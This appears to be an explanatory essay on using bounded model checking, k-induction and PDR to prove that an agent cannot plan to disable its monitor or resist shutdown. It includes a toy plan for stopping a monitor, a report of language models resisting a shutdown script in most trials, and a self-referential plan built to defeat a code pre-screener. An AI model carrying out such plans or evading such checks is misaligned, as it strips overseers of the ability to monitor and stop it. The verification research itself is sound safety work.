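# Can bounded verification certify that an agent's planner cannot reach plans that interfere with oversight?

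## Plans, budgets and interference with oversight

Bounded verification is a family of methods for checking whether a system can reach a forbidden condition within a stated limit. An engineer models the system, specifies the condition and sets the limit, and a program then checks every sequence of events that the limit allows. The program either finds a sequence that ends in the forbidden condition or proves that none exists within the limit. Hardware designers run these checks on circuits, and software engineers run them on the code in embedded devices.

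In AI safety, the system is an agent that chooses its own actions to finish a task. An agent that administers a company's servers may be able to switch off the software that monitors it, or lock out the people who could stop it. A proof that no sequence of its actions can do either would give those people a reason for confidence that does not depend on the agent behaving well. The strength of that reason depends on what the model contains, whether the proof covers every possible planner or only one, and what kind of limit the engineer chose.

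### A model small enough to check by hand

Suppose an agent maintains a server while a monitoring program records what the agent does. Four true-or-false variables describe the situation: w is true while a maintenance window is open, k is true once the agent holds the administrator's key, m is true while the monitor runs, and t is true once the maintenance task is done. At the start, only m is true. The agent has five actions.

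| Action | Needs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| open | nothing | w becomes true |
| fetch | w | k becomes true |
| stop | w and k | m becomes false |
| work | w | t becomes true |
| close | w | w becomes false |

This is a transition system, a model made of states, a start state, and actions that lead from one state to another. Each state here is one setting of the four variables, so there are sixteen. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard form for such models in automated planning, which consists of a set of variables, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. Each action has preconditions, a list of variables it makes true, a list it makes false, and a cost. Variables on neither list keep their values.

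A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out from the start state. For example, "open, work" is a plan, but "work, open" is not, because work needs an open window. Planning researchers usually also require a plan to reach the goal. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), a plan turns the initial state into one that satisfies the goal, as when a truck in Paris delivers a package to London. The broader definition suits safety questions better, because an agent can do damage on the way to its goal or without ever reaching it. The planner is the part of the agent that chooses plans. It may be a search program, a language model, or a policy, which is a rule (often a trained network) that picks the next action based on the current state.

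The engineer wants the monitor to be running in every state the agent can reach. This is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. *Formal Verification of Safety Properties Using Interpolation and k-induction* (2022) contrasts it with a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. A finite run of events can violate a safety property but never a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen later. Oversight also involves liveness properties, such as the requirement that every shutdown request eventually takes effect. A search of limited length can refute that requirement only after someone adds a deadline.

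A counterexample is a concrete plan that breaks the property. *Continuous Verification of Large Embedded Software using SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking* (2009) defines it formally as a sequence of states that begins at a permitted start state and follows the transition relation at every step. In the maintenance model, the plan `open`, `fetch`, `stop` produces the shortest counterexample. Stopping the monitor requires the key, taking the key requires an open window, and only `open` opens the window. Of the agent's fourteen three-step plans, only this one ends with the monitor off.

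Nobody needs to list plans one by one to find it. In bounded model checking, a logic solver looks for a solution to a formula that describes a run of n steps ending in a bad state:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) ∧ ¬P(sₙ)

Here I holds of start states, T holds of two states when some action leads from one to the other, and P is the safety property. *Functional Reduction to Speed Up Bounded Model Checking* (2025) gives the usual procedure: the solver tests the start state by itself, then runs of one step, then longer ones, and keeps what it has learned from each round. A solution is itself a run of the system, as *Synthesizing Update Schedules with Game-Based Extension of Bounded Model Checking* (2026) points out, so the engineer can read the offending plan straight off it. For the maintenance model the formula has no solution at n = 0, 1 or 2 and exactly one plan behind its solution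 at n = 3. (Verification papers mostly write k for the number of steps; in the maintenance model k always means the key.)

One repair is to add a variable a, true if a person has approved the use of the key, and to make fetch require a as well as w. The variable starts false and no action of the agent sets it, so fetch can never run. This means the agent never holds the key, so stop can never run. The model now has thirty-two possible states, but the agent can reach only four of them, in which the window is open or shut and the task is done or not. The monitor runs in all four, and the agent can still do its job by running open and then work.

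That argument depends entirely on the line about a. If the real agent can send messages, it might persuade an administrator to approve, and the repaired model has no action that represents this. The proof also doesn't cover what happens after a person approves for good reasons, since a is then true and the original three-step plan is available again.

### What counts as interference

In the example, a stopped monitor stands for interference with oversight in general, which is harder to define. Much of the literature goes back to *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, and they set at least four requirements. The system should tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair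 broken safety measures, or at least report them. It should also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

For the simpler case of a shutdown button, they wrote five criteria for the agent's utility function, the numerical score whose expected value the agent maximises. The function must give the agent reason to shut down when someone presses the button, but no reason either to prevent the press or to cause it. It must give the agent reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its ordinary goal.

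A rule against preventing a press of the shutdown button is hard to combine with a rule against causing one. Soares and colleagues tried the obvious design, in which the agent is scored on its ordinary goal while the button is unpressed and gets a fixed score for shutting down after a press. Suppose the agent can give up some of its score to make a press less likely. They proved that it does better by doing so if the shutdown score is low enough. If the shutdown score is high enough, the agent does better by giving up some of its score to make a press more likely, which could mean misbehaving on purpose to alarm its programmers.

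These criteria concern incentives, which a transition system does not have, so a verifier searching for interference needs a condition on states or actions. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supplies one by restating the criteria for an agent that acts over many rounds. Its "no switch interference" condition forbids moves that disable, hide or press the off-switch, and moves that raise the expected loss of human control above what doing nothing would bring. Nayebi represents that loss as a meter between 0 and 1. Each action raises the meter by an amount the designer sets according to the action's risk, plus a little random noise.

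The ban on disabling the switch applies directly to the maintenance model, with the monitor in place of the switch. The meter is stricter. If the designer gives fetch a positive push and doing nothing a push of zero, taking the key already counts as interference, so the shortest interfering plan has two steps (open, fetch). A search of up to two steps would therefore find an interfering plan under the meter but not under the ban, even though the agent and the server are the same.

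A looser condition may also be reasonable, because administrators sometimes have good reason to stop a monitor, for instance to update it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the right shutdown behaviour depends on the circumstances. He requires only that, in circumstances specified in the definition, an agent shut down on request and not try to prevent requests. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing a shutdown, since an agent about to do catastrophic harm might do well to encourage one. A formal model can express such circumstances as extra conditions on the bad state, for example by replacing "monitor off" with "monitor off without approval".

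Under European law, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Most verification work needs only a similar definition, in which an interfering plan is one that reaches a state where people can no longer monitor, stop or correct the agent. This covers plans that disable the stop button or the monitor, or that lock out the administrator. It covers deception only if the model includes a variable for what the overseers believe, and few models do.

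### Three claims that a proof might support

If a verifier searches for plans that interfere with oversight and finds none, the result might support any of three claims. The model claim is that no interfering plan exists in the transition system. The planner claim is that this planner would not return such a plan on the tasks it will get. The computation claim is that this planner, with a given amount of computing power, would not find such a plan even if its task were to look for one.

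In the original maintenance model, the model claim is false because an interfering plan exists. But the planner claim holds for a planner that looks for the shortest way to finish the task, since it returns the plan open, work and never touches the key. Shrinah and Eder (2018) based a method on this difference in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*. In one of their examples, a diver must photograph an underwater location in a cave and return to the surface. A checker that ignores the goal finds that the diver can take one oxygen tank, swim in and drown. No sound planner would return that sequence, because it does not achieve the goal. When they restricted the search to plans that reach the goal, and to planners that never add needless steps, the counterexamples disappeared.

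A claim about the planner gives engineers fewer false alarms, but it is a weaker result for oversight than it looks because it depends on the agent's goal and surroundings. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates this with a small game. An agent can take its best action for a payoff of 10, or first unplug its off-switch, which lowers the payoff by 1. Suppose a person will want to stop the agent. If the agent can ignore stop requests, it does best to leave the switch alone and ignore the request, for a payoff of 10. If an engineer makes stop requests always take effect, leaving the switch alone earns 0 and unplugging it earns 9. Unplugging was always available, but this safety improvement makes it the best choice.

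Whether an agent defers to oversight depends on its beliefs as well as its payoffs. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) counts an agent as corrigible if it expects to do at least as well by waiting for a person's approval as by acting at once or switching itself off. Suppose the agent's belief about the value of its action is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratically the person decides. The paper proves that the agent defers exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). With β = 1 and σ = 2, the threshold is 2, so an agent that expects a value of 1.5 waits. If it gathers evidence until σ falls to 1 and still expects 1.5, the threshold is 0.5 and it acts without asking. The paper also shows that agents that each defer when the others are switched off can fail to defer as a group, so verifying each agent's planner separately does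 not establish that the group will defer.

Tests of behaviour bear on the planner claim too, and they show the same instability. Thorstad recounts an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models worked through maths problems and learned partway that their next request would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. A prompt telling them to comply cut the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. The prompt removed none of the interfering plans available to the models. The method in *ShutdownMod* (2026) makes such tests easier to produce. Researchers take recordings of agents at work, insert a shutdown request partway through, and give the agent a way to verify that the request is genuine. An agent that halts every time has earned some trust on requests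 of that sort, but it may still be able to resist them.

The model claim does not depend on the planner. If the transition system contains no interfering plan, no planner can find one, whatever its goal or computing power. This makes the claim attractive for language-model agents, whose operators replace the underlying model every few months. Baheri and Wei (2026) derive a related probabilistic claim in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They describe an agent's situation by a few true-or-false facts, much like w and k above, and put a filter between the agent and its tools. From logs, they compute an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The limit holds for any agent behind the filter, provided the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever agent takes it. That condition is met when a file system deletes a file,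 but not when the response comes from an administrator who has come to trust one agent more than another.

Soares and colleagues raised an objection that applies even to a true model claim. They argue that programmers should not build a system that searches for ways around them, even if they expect the search to fail. This seems right as design advice, but the proof still has value, because a proof that covers every planner also covers hostile ones. The danger is in what the modeller left out, which a planner searching for interfering plans will exploit and a planner with no such aim probably will not. The objection is stronger against the computation claim, where an interfering plan is known to exist or may exist, and only the amount of computation needed to find it prevents the planner from using it.

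### Steps, action cost and computation

All three claims can come with different kinds of limits. A budget is what the planner may spend, while a bound is the plan length or cost up to which a verification result holds. A result with a bound of two steps covers a planner with a budget of two steps, but not one with a budget of three.

Steps are the simplest unit. Nayebi proves that a verifier can efficiently check an agent over a fixed number of interaction steps, although no program can settle the question for every agent over unlimited time. Baheri and Wei limit the number of tool calls in a task, counting only executed calls, not those the filter blocks. The modeller has to decide what counts as one step. If the maintenance agent can put fetch and stop into a single script, it can turn off the monitor in two steps, and a proof that covers two-step plans of the original five actions no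 longer applies.

Action cost measures something other than plan length, such as money, fuel or risk. Dold and colleagues produce certificates, written proofs that an independent program can check, showing that no plan reaches the goal for less than a cost B. To use one for oversight, the verifier makes "monitor off" the goal. If fetch costs 5 and every other action costs 1, the lowest-cost interfering plan costs 7, and a certificate for B = 7 is correct even though the plan takes only three steps. If open and close cost nothing, an agent can alternate them indefinitely without adding to the plan's cost, so a cost bound has to cover plans of every length. A step bound limits only the number of actions, whatever they cost.

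Computation is the time and memory a planner uses before it acts. A planner that can store only four states of the maintenance model may or may not find the plan that turns the monitor off, depending on how it searches. If it explores level by level, it fills its memory with the start state, the state after open, and the two new states that fetch and work lead to. The monitor runs in all four, so the search ends without finding the plan. If it follows one branch as far as it goes and happens to try fetch and then stop after open, the fourth state it stores is the one with the monitor off. The memory limit and the three-step plan are the same in both cases, so a claim about computation has to name the search method as well as the amount of memory or time.

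With language models, the planning method itself keeps changing. Corrêa and colleagues gave 360 planning tasks to several generations of models and to conventional planners. The conventional planners had thirty minutes and eight gibibytes of memory per task, and the best of them solved 234. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Gemini sometimes used its full limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. The plans existed all along, so GPT-3.5's score of zero did not show that language models would be unable to find them a few years later.

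## What a proof up to k steps says about longer plans

A bounded check of the maintenance model passes at two steps and fails at three. The two-step result is correct, but an engineer who stopped there would have missed the plan that turns the monitor off. A proof up to some number of steps covers longer plans only if the engineer knows something more about the model, such as how far the most distant state is from the start or a condition that every action preserves.

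### One copy of the variables for each moment

A SAT solver does the checking. It takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. The formula has no built-in way to represent time, so the verification tool makes a copy of every variable for each moment. A two-step run of the maintenance model has three moments and four variables, which gives twelve copies: w₀, k₀, m₀ and t₀ at the start, the same four with subscript 1 after the first action, and again with subscript 2 after the second.

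The start condition is ¬w₀ ∧ ¬k₀ ∧ m₀ ∧ ¬t₀, and the violation is ¬m₂. In between, each pair of neighbouring moments has to match one of the five actions. If the first action is fetch, the copies satisfy

w₀ ∧ k₁ ∧ (w₁ ↔ w₀) ∧ (m₁ ↔ m₀) ∧ (t₁ ↔ t₀)

In words, the window was open, the agent now holds the key, and nothing else changed. The tool writes one such condition for each action, joins the five with "or", and repeats the result with higher subscripts for the second step. The parts about what stays the same are necessary because without them m could become false during the actions open or work, and the solver would return plans that the agent cannot carry out.

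A two-step plan cannot include open before fetch and stop, so the solver finds the formula unsatisfiable. With three steps, the solver returns values for sixteen variables, which the tool translates into the plan open, fetch, stop.

This formula detects a violation only in the final state. *Computational challenges in bounded model checking* (Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, 2005) uses a version that detects a violation in any state up to the bound. The difference matters if the tool skips some plan lengths. For example, if the agent could restart the monitor, a check of only the state after four steps would miss a plan that stopped the monitor at step three and restarted it at step four.

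Bounded search can also refute some liveness properties that have no deadline. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999), which introduced bounded model checking, describes a search for runs that return to an earlier state, since such a run can repeat the loop forever. In the maintenance model, open followed by close leads back to the start. The agent can repeat this pair indefinitely, so two steps are enough to refute the property that the task eventually gets done.

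### The planner's formula

If the engineer replaces "monitor off" with "package delivered", the formula becomes a planning problem. Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed finding plans this way in 1992, seven years before Biere and colleagues applied the idea to circuits. In *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability*, Kautz recalls that the method began as a way to generate interesting problems for SAT solvers and looked impractical for planning until 1996, when the program Satplan proved competitive with other planners. Rintanen's *Planning and SAT* (2021) builds the planning formula from a start condition, one copy of the transition formula per step, and a goal that must hold after the last step, which is the bounded model checking formula when the goal is "monitor off".

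A verifier searching for an interfering plan runs the same computation as a SAT-based planner trying to produce one. A better solver raises the bound that the verifier can check, but also lets the planner find longer plans.

Planners also save work by putting several actions into one step, so a bound of k steps can cover plans with more than k actions. In Rintanen's example, a planner can nest four Russian dolls in three steps if actions can share a step only when their order makes no difference, but in one step if they can share it whenever at least one order works. Under the looser rule, the maintenance agent can carry out a five-action plan in three steps. It opens the window in the first, fetches the key and then does the work in the second, and stops the monitor and then closes the window in the third.

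### Bounds that settle every length

In the maintenance model the agent can reach twelve of the sixteen states, all within five steps of the start. A property that passes every check from zero to five steps therefore holds for plans of every length, because any state a longer plan ends in can also be reached in at most five steps. The furthest state takes all five: open, fetch, stop, work and close. In that state the task is done and the window is shut, so the server looks finished, but the monitor is off. An engineer checking whether the agent can reach it would find no such plan in the checks up to four steps, but would find one at five.

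In the repaired version, where fetch needs an approval that no action supplies, the agent can reach only four states, and the furthest takes three steps (open, work, close). Checking every plan of up to three steps and finding none that stops the monitor therefore proves that no plan of any length stops it.

Clarke and colleagues call a bound like this a completeness threshold, meaning that if no counterexample exists up to that length, none exists at all. They also point out that the smallest such threshold is zero if the property is true and the length of the shortest counterexample if it is false. Finding the smallest threshold is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the property is true, so engineers use a larger one that they can calculate from the model's structure without knowing which states are bad.

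That larger threshold can be very large even when the model is small. Suppose the original maintenance agent has a sixth action, wait, which adds one to a 20-bit counter that starts at zero, and stop works only once the counter is full. Filling the counter takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 waits. With open, fetch and stop, the shortest interfering plan has 1,048,578 steps. Every check up to 1,048,577 steps correctly passes. The check that finds the plan needs 24 variables at each of 1,048,579 moments, or about 25 million variable copies.

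Although the plan is long, a short script with a loop can carry it out in under eighteen minutes at a thousand actions per second. If the operator limits the agent to ten thousand actions per session, a proof up to ten thousand steps covers everything the agent can do in a session that begins from the modelled start state. But if the key and the counter carry over from one session to the next, later sessions can begin from other states, and the agent can stop the monitor in its 105th session without ever exceeding the limit.

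Published checks sometimes stop at a bound because nobody knows a threshold, meaning a length at which the check would also cover everything longer. Biere and colleagues had no threshold for a circuit that gives users access to a shared resource one at a time, so they showed only that there were no counterexamples of lengths five and ten. With fifteen users, one of their solvers took a second at length five and 168 seconds at length ten. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies the same approach to planning problems that mix discrete actions with continuous quantities. On one problem, the checker ran for more than 48 hours without finishing any bound above 13 steps, and the work draws no conclusion about longer plans.

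### Measuring the size of a model

Three measures of a model's state graph can serve as thresholds, differing in which routes they count. *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths* (Abdulaziz and Berger, 2021) compares them with each other and with the crudest threshold, the number of states minus one.

| Measure | Definition | Maintenance model | With the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
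| Diameter | Longest of the shortest routes between any two connected states, in steps | 5 | 1,048,580 |
| Recurrence diameter | Longest route that never visits a state twice, in steps | 5 | 2,097,157 |
| Traversal diameter | Most states that any one route visits, with repeats allowed, minus one | 7 | 2,097,157 |
| Number of states minus one | All settings of the variables, minus one | 15 | 16,777,215 |

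The recurrence diameter works as a threshold because a shortest plan never visits a state twice. If it did, removing the steps between the two visits would give a shorter plan. The traversal diameter is larger in the maintenance model because an agent that keeps closing and reopening the window passes through extra states without getting any further.

The gaps can be much wider. Abdulaziz and Berger describe a model with four states, each leading directly to every other, which has a diameter of 1 and a recurrence diameter of 3. In another, a central state connects to n outer states and back. The recurrence diameter is 2 because a route without repeated states has at most two steps, but the traversal diameter is n because a route with repeats can visit every state.

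These definitions cover all the states of a model, including those that the agent can never reach. Clarke and colleagues note that for safety properties, it is enough to measure distance from the start state. In the repaired maintenance model, the diameter over all thirty-two states is still 5, because half of those states already have the approval in place and behave just like the original model. But the furthest reachable state is only three steps from the start.

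Computing any of the measures exactly is hard. If a program can list every state, it can find the traversal diameter in time proportional to the size of the state graph, and the diameter in somewhat more. Computing the recurrence diameter is NP-hard even with that list, so every known method can take time exponential in the list's size. Listing the states is also hard, because each added variable doubles their number. For a model described by variables and actions, computing the recurrence diameter is NEXP-hard, and the known methods can take time doubly exponential in the size of the description.

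The recurrence diameter is still easier to test in practice. Biere and colleagues showed that an ordinary SAT solver can check whether every path of a given length repeats a state. Testing the diameter requires a more powerful kind of solver, because it must determine whether every long path has a shorter substitute, which combines "for all" with "there exists". For a circuit that rotates ten registers, they took one second to prove that the recurrence diameter was ten and another 55 seconds to check the property itself.

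For larger models, Abdulaziz and Berger split the description into parts with few variables, measure each part, and combine the results into an upper bound for the whole. They cannot use the diameter to measure the parts, because the parts' diameters do not limit the diameter of the whole, but they can use the recurrence or traversal diameter. Their first method gave the solver a complete state graph for each part, and within twenty minutes and four gigabytes of memory it produced bounds for fewer than one problem in a thousand. A second method, which let the solver construct the graph as it searched, did far better, but the largest recurrence diameter it computed for a part was 93.

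Their benchmarks comprised 3,230 planning problems from twenty domains. Using traversal diameters alone, the method found plan-length bounds below a billion for 1,555 problems. A mixed method, which used recurrence diameters for small parts and traversal diameters for the others, found such bounds for only 1,312, but many were much tighter. In Logistics, a domain about delivering packages, the average bound fell from about 400,000 steps to about 4,000, though the mixed method bounded only 200 of the 407 problems, compared with 406 for traversal diameters alone. The researchers then used the bounds to set the plan length that Madagascar, a SAT-based planner, would search for. It solved 449 problems with the traversal bounds and 511 with the mixed ones. In the Zeno domain, however, where the recurrence diameter took too long to compute, the number solved fell from 31 to 1.

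These gains measure how often a planner found a plan, which is easier than proving that none exists. Clifton and Gretton (2021), in *Computing Multiple PDR Steps in a Single SAT Call*, attempted such proofs for planning problems known to have no solution. They obtained thresholds below 10,000 steps for 22 problems, and Madagascar, running for up to 220 hours on each, completed the proof for five.

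A threshold for plan length can also fail when the budget is in action cost. Abdulaziz (2021), in *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability*, gives a model with a diameter of 1 in which one action reaches the goal at a cost of 3, while a detour of two actions costs 2. Checking only one-step plans would wrongly suggest that an agent with a budget of 2 could not reach the goal. Abdulaziz proves that the recurrence diameter remains a safe threshold when actions have costs, because removing a loop from a plan never increases its cost. He also proposes a tighter threshold, the sublist diameter, which measures how short any plan can be made by deleting actions while keeping the rest in order and ending in the same state.

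### Proofs that do not count steps

Induction does not need a threshold. If a condition is true at the start and every action preserves it, then it is true after any number of actions. Such a condition is called an invariant. In the repaired maintenance model, "m is true" holds in every reachable state, but induction on this condition alone fails because one action does not always preserve it. In a state where the window is open, the agent holds the key and the monitor is running, the action stop makes m false. The agent can never reach that state, but the condition "m is true" does not rule it out.

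The stronger condition "a is false, k is false and m is true" does work. It holds at the start. Fetch cannot run while a is false, and stop cannot run while k is false. The other actions (open, work and close) change only w and t. So every action preserves the condition, and since the condition includes "m is true", the monitor is still running after a plan of any length. The same proof works if the repaired model also has the 20-bit counter. The counter raises the threshold above a million steps but adds only one action to check, wait, which changes nothing except the counter.

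Someone has to find the stronger condition, however. *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, 2000) describes a method, now called k-induction, that avoids this search by using a history of k states in a row. The base case checks that the first k states of every run are good. The inductive step checks that any k good states in a row, all different, lead only to another good state. With k equal to 1, this is ordinary induction, which is sometimes enough. The paper's example is a ring of three bits in which exactly one bit is on and moves round by one place at every step. Any state with exactly one bit on leads to another such state, so the proof succeeds with k equal to 1.

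The repaired maintenance model needs k = 5. In the inductive step, the solver may start from any state, including unreachable ones, so it can start with approval given, the window shut and no key. The agent then opens the window, fetches the key, does the work and stops the monitor, which gives four good states followed by a bad one. No run of five different good states leads to a bad one, so the step succeeds at k = 5. If states could repeat, the agent could open and close the window any number of times before stopping the monitor, and the step would fail for every k.

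Sheeran and colleagues also stop once they have checked every path from the start that never repeats a state. For this model, that happens sooner, after three steps. With the counter added, both kinds of proof require paths of about two million steps. Requiring all states to differ makes the formula grow with the square of the path length. Most of the hardware Sheeran and colleagues tried needed only short histories, but they expected some deep systems to be beyond the method.

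In *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling*, Bradley automated the search for a stronger condition with an algorithm called IC3, now also known as property-directed reachability (PDR). Each solver query covers one step, and the algorithm keeps a series of conditions called frames. Frame 0 describes the start state, and frame i is true in every state that the agent can reach within i steps, though it may be true in others too. According to lecture slides from TU Graz (2026), each frame allows every state the previous one allows, every frame implies the safety property, and any action from a state in one frame leads to a state in the next.

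On the repaired maintenance model, the algorithm could run as follows. Frame 1 begins as "m is true". The solver finds a state in frame 1 where the window is open and the agent holds the key, so one action would stop the monitor. The algorithm then checks whether the agent can reach that state in one step from the start. The agent cannot get the key in that one step, so the algorithm adds "k is false" to frame 1.

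Frame 2 also begins as "m is true", and the algorithm finds the same state there. This time frame 1 contains a predecessor, a state with the window open and approval given, from which the agent could fetch the key. Approval is false at the start and no action supplies it, so the algorithm adds "a is false" to frame 1. Now no action from frame 1 yields the key, so it can add "k is false" to frame 2. It also carries "a is false" forward to frame 2, which makes the two frames identical. Every action from that frame leads back into it, so the frame is an invariant, the same condition as before, with a false, k false and m true.

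Real runs learn far more conditions and may take many frames to converge, but they never need a formula with a copy of the variables for every step. In *Property Directed Reachability for Planning Revisited*, Clifton and Gretton (2023) name two weaknesses of step-by-step formulas that PDR was meant to fix: they make it difficult to prove that no plan exists, and they need a lot of memory when the shortest plan is long. *Property Directed Reachability for Automated Planning* first adapted PDR to planning. The planning versions that Clifton and Gretton describe work backwards, so each frame covers the states from which an agent could reach the goal within a given number of steps.

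In 2021, Clifton and Gretton compared a PDR planner with Madagascar on 270 problems that have no solution. Madagascar had to prove that there was no plan within a fixed number of steps, each of which could contain several actions, while the PDR planner had to prove that there was no plan of any length.

| Result to prove | Problems settled, out of 270 |
|---|---|
| No plan within 10 steps | 235 |
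| No plan within 20 steps | 148 |
| No plan within 40 steps | 70 |
| No plan within 80 steps | 57 |
| No plan of any length (PDR) | 90 |

Proving that no plan of any length reaches the goal was easier overall than proving that no plan does so within 40 or 80 steps. A step-by-step proof has to deal with longer and longer combinations of actions, while an invariant can ignore them if it captures why the goal is out of reach. But the advantage depends on the problem. Of twenty sliding-tile puzzles, Madagascar settled all at 20 steps and none at 40, while PDR settled none. Of twenty problems about transferring documents, Madagascar settled nine even at 80 steps, while PDR settled four.

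An invariant can also be checked by a second program. Eriksson and Helmert (2020), in *Certified Unsolvability for SAT Planning with Property Directed Reachability*, showed that PDR can produce such checkable proofs with only minimal changes to the algorithm, so an engineer need not trust the planner when it finds no plan.

If PDR runs out of time before two frames coincide, frames 0 to n still rule out every counterexample of up to n steps, by the rules that TU Graz sets out. PDR cannot find an invariant on the unrepaired model with the counter, because an interfering plan exists. But an engineer who stopped it after a thousand frames without a counterexample would have a correct proof that no interfering plan has a thousand steps or fewer.

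## Limits that hold for every checker

Induction settles the repaired maintenance model for plans of every length because the agent has only five actions, each with a fixed effect. An agent that can write and run its own programs has no such short list, so checking it means predicting what arbitrary code will do. Mathematicians have proved limits on such predictions that apply to every solver.

### Why no program can check every agent

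The best-known limit is the undecidability of Turing's halting problem, which means that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program ever stops on that input. If such a program D existed, someone could use it to write a program G that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when run on its own text. G then does the opposite of what D answers, looping forever if D answers "stops" and stopping if D answers "loops". D is therefore wrong about what G does when run on its own text, so D cannot exist.

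The same limit applies to interference. Suppose a checker V could determine, for every agent, whether the agent will ever stop the monitor. For any program P, we can write an agent that runs P privately, without touching the server, and carries out open, fetch and stop if P finishes. This agent stops the monitor exactly when P finishes, so V could be used to determine whether any program finishes. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

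Nayebi uses this argument to prove that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent could ever violate the corrigibility conditions. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies it to a gatekeeper that reads an AI assistant's programs and decides which may run. The limit holds even if the gatekeeper can read all the code and has no time limit. Randomness doesn't help either, because a randomised checker that is right at least two-thirds of the time on every program could be converted into a deterministic one that is always right.

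Studying the language model alone does not avoid the problem once the model can call a computer, even though the model does a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows this with an agent whose two-line rule is to run a harmless program p on the user's input and then, if p finishes, run a dangerous program q. The rule is transparent and always picks the next action at once. Yet for some choices of p, no program can decide which inputs lead to q, because that depends on whether p finishes.

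These limits do not rule out a proof about a particular agent. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. A proof of the conjecture would certify this program, but the same checker would still be unable to settle some others.

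Pérez-Acle also asks what evidence can establish if a machine must check it in finite time. The answer depends on the requirement.

| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Published output never depends on a secret | No | No |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | No | No |
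| Any of these, judged on the first T steps only | Yes | Yes, at a cost of about T steps |

Anyone who runs an interfering agent for long enough will see the monitor stop, but a thousand hours without interference do not rule it out in the next hour. The requirement that every shutdown request eventually gets an answer is a liveness property, so even a violation may be impossible to prove. Pérez-Acle therefore advises rule-writers to require something visible, such as a call to an audit program before the first write. A short log can prove that the call happened, but not that the monitor will keep running afterwards.

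### What a time limit changes

Operators usually limit how long an agent's code may run. With a limit of T steps, a checker can always find out whether the code interferes with oversight by running it for T steps and watching. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can read the code and answer correctly for every plan any sooner than that.

Let D be a checker that takes a plan and a limit T and always answers correctly whether the plan performs the forbidden action within T steps. Pérez-Acle builds a plan, d_T, that works as follows:

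1. It reconstructs its own text. Any general-purpose programming language allows this, in the same way that a programmer can write a program that prints its own source code.
2. It runs D on that text with the limit T, and does nothing visible in the meantime.
3. If D answers "permitted", it performs the forbidden action at once. If D answers "forbidden", it stops without performing it.

Suppose D takes t steps to reach its verdict on d_T. Running D inside d_T adds some overhead, so d_T needs about c·t steps to get the verdict, where c depends on D but not on T. If c·t is comfortably less than T, d_T has time to act on the verdict. A verdict of "permitted" is then wrong because d_T takes the forbidden action within the limit, and a verdict of "forbidden" is wrong because d_T never takes it. Since D is always correct, it must take at least about T/c steps on this plan.

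The plan is short, and only the number T in its text changes. T takes 20 binary digits for a million steps and 40 for a trillion, so adding 20 digits to the plan makes the checker do about a million times as much work.

This limits pre-screening, in which a checker approves code before it runs. The alternative is a sandbox, an isolated environment that runs the code for up to T steps and blocks the forbidden action if the code attempts it. In the worst case, an always-correct pre-screener takes as long as the sandbox, up to a constant factor. A checker that is faster on every plan must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer.

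Checking a plan remains difficult even when the agent's computer is finite. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m configurations, so if it has not interfered after 2^m steps, it is repeating itself and never will. But any always-correct checker needs on the order of 2^m steps for some plan of roughly m bits. For 64 bits, or eight bytes, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps, or about 585 years at a billion steps per second. The checker also needs at least as much memory as the programs it checks, minus a fixed amount.

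Pérez-Acle tested the construction on eight simple checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. One checker simulated all the allowed steps and correctly judged the plan written against it at every limit. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated half the allowed steps, one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, and one that tossed a coin. The checker that stopped halfway returned its verdict after T/2 + 1 steps, and the plan performed the forbidden action two steps later.

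Writing the plan d_T requires the checker's code. An agent that has a copy can do this mechanically, but an agent without one might not be able to. Keeping the code secret therefore supports only a claim about which plans the planner can find, and that claim fails if the code leaks.

The sandbox shows only whether the run it reproduces is safe. Pérez-Acle judges safety on a single fixed input in an environment that never changes. If the maintenance agent reads 30 yes-or-no facts from the server before acting, there are about a billion possible runs, and a clean test of one is little evidence that the others are safe.

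### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

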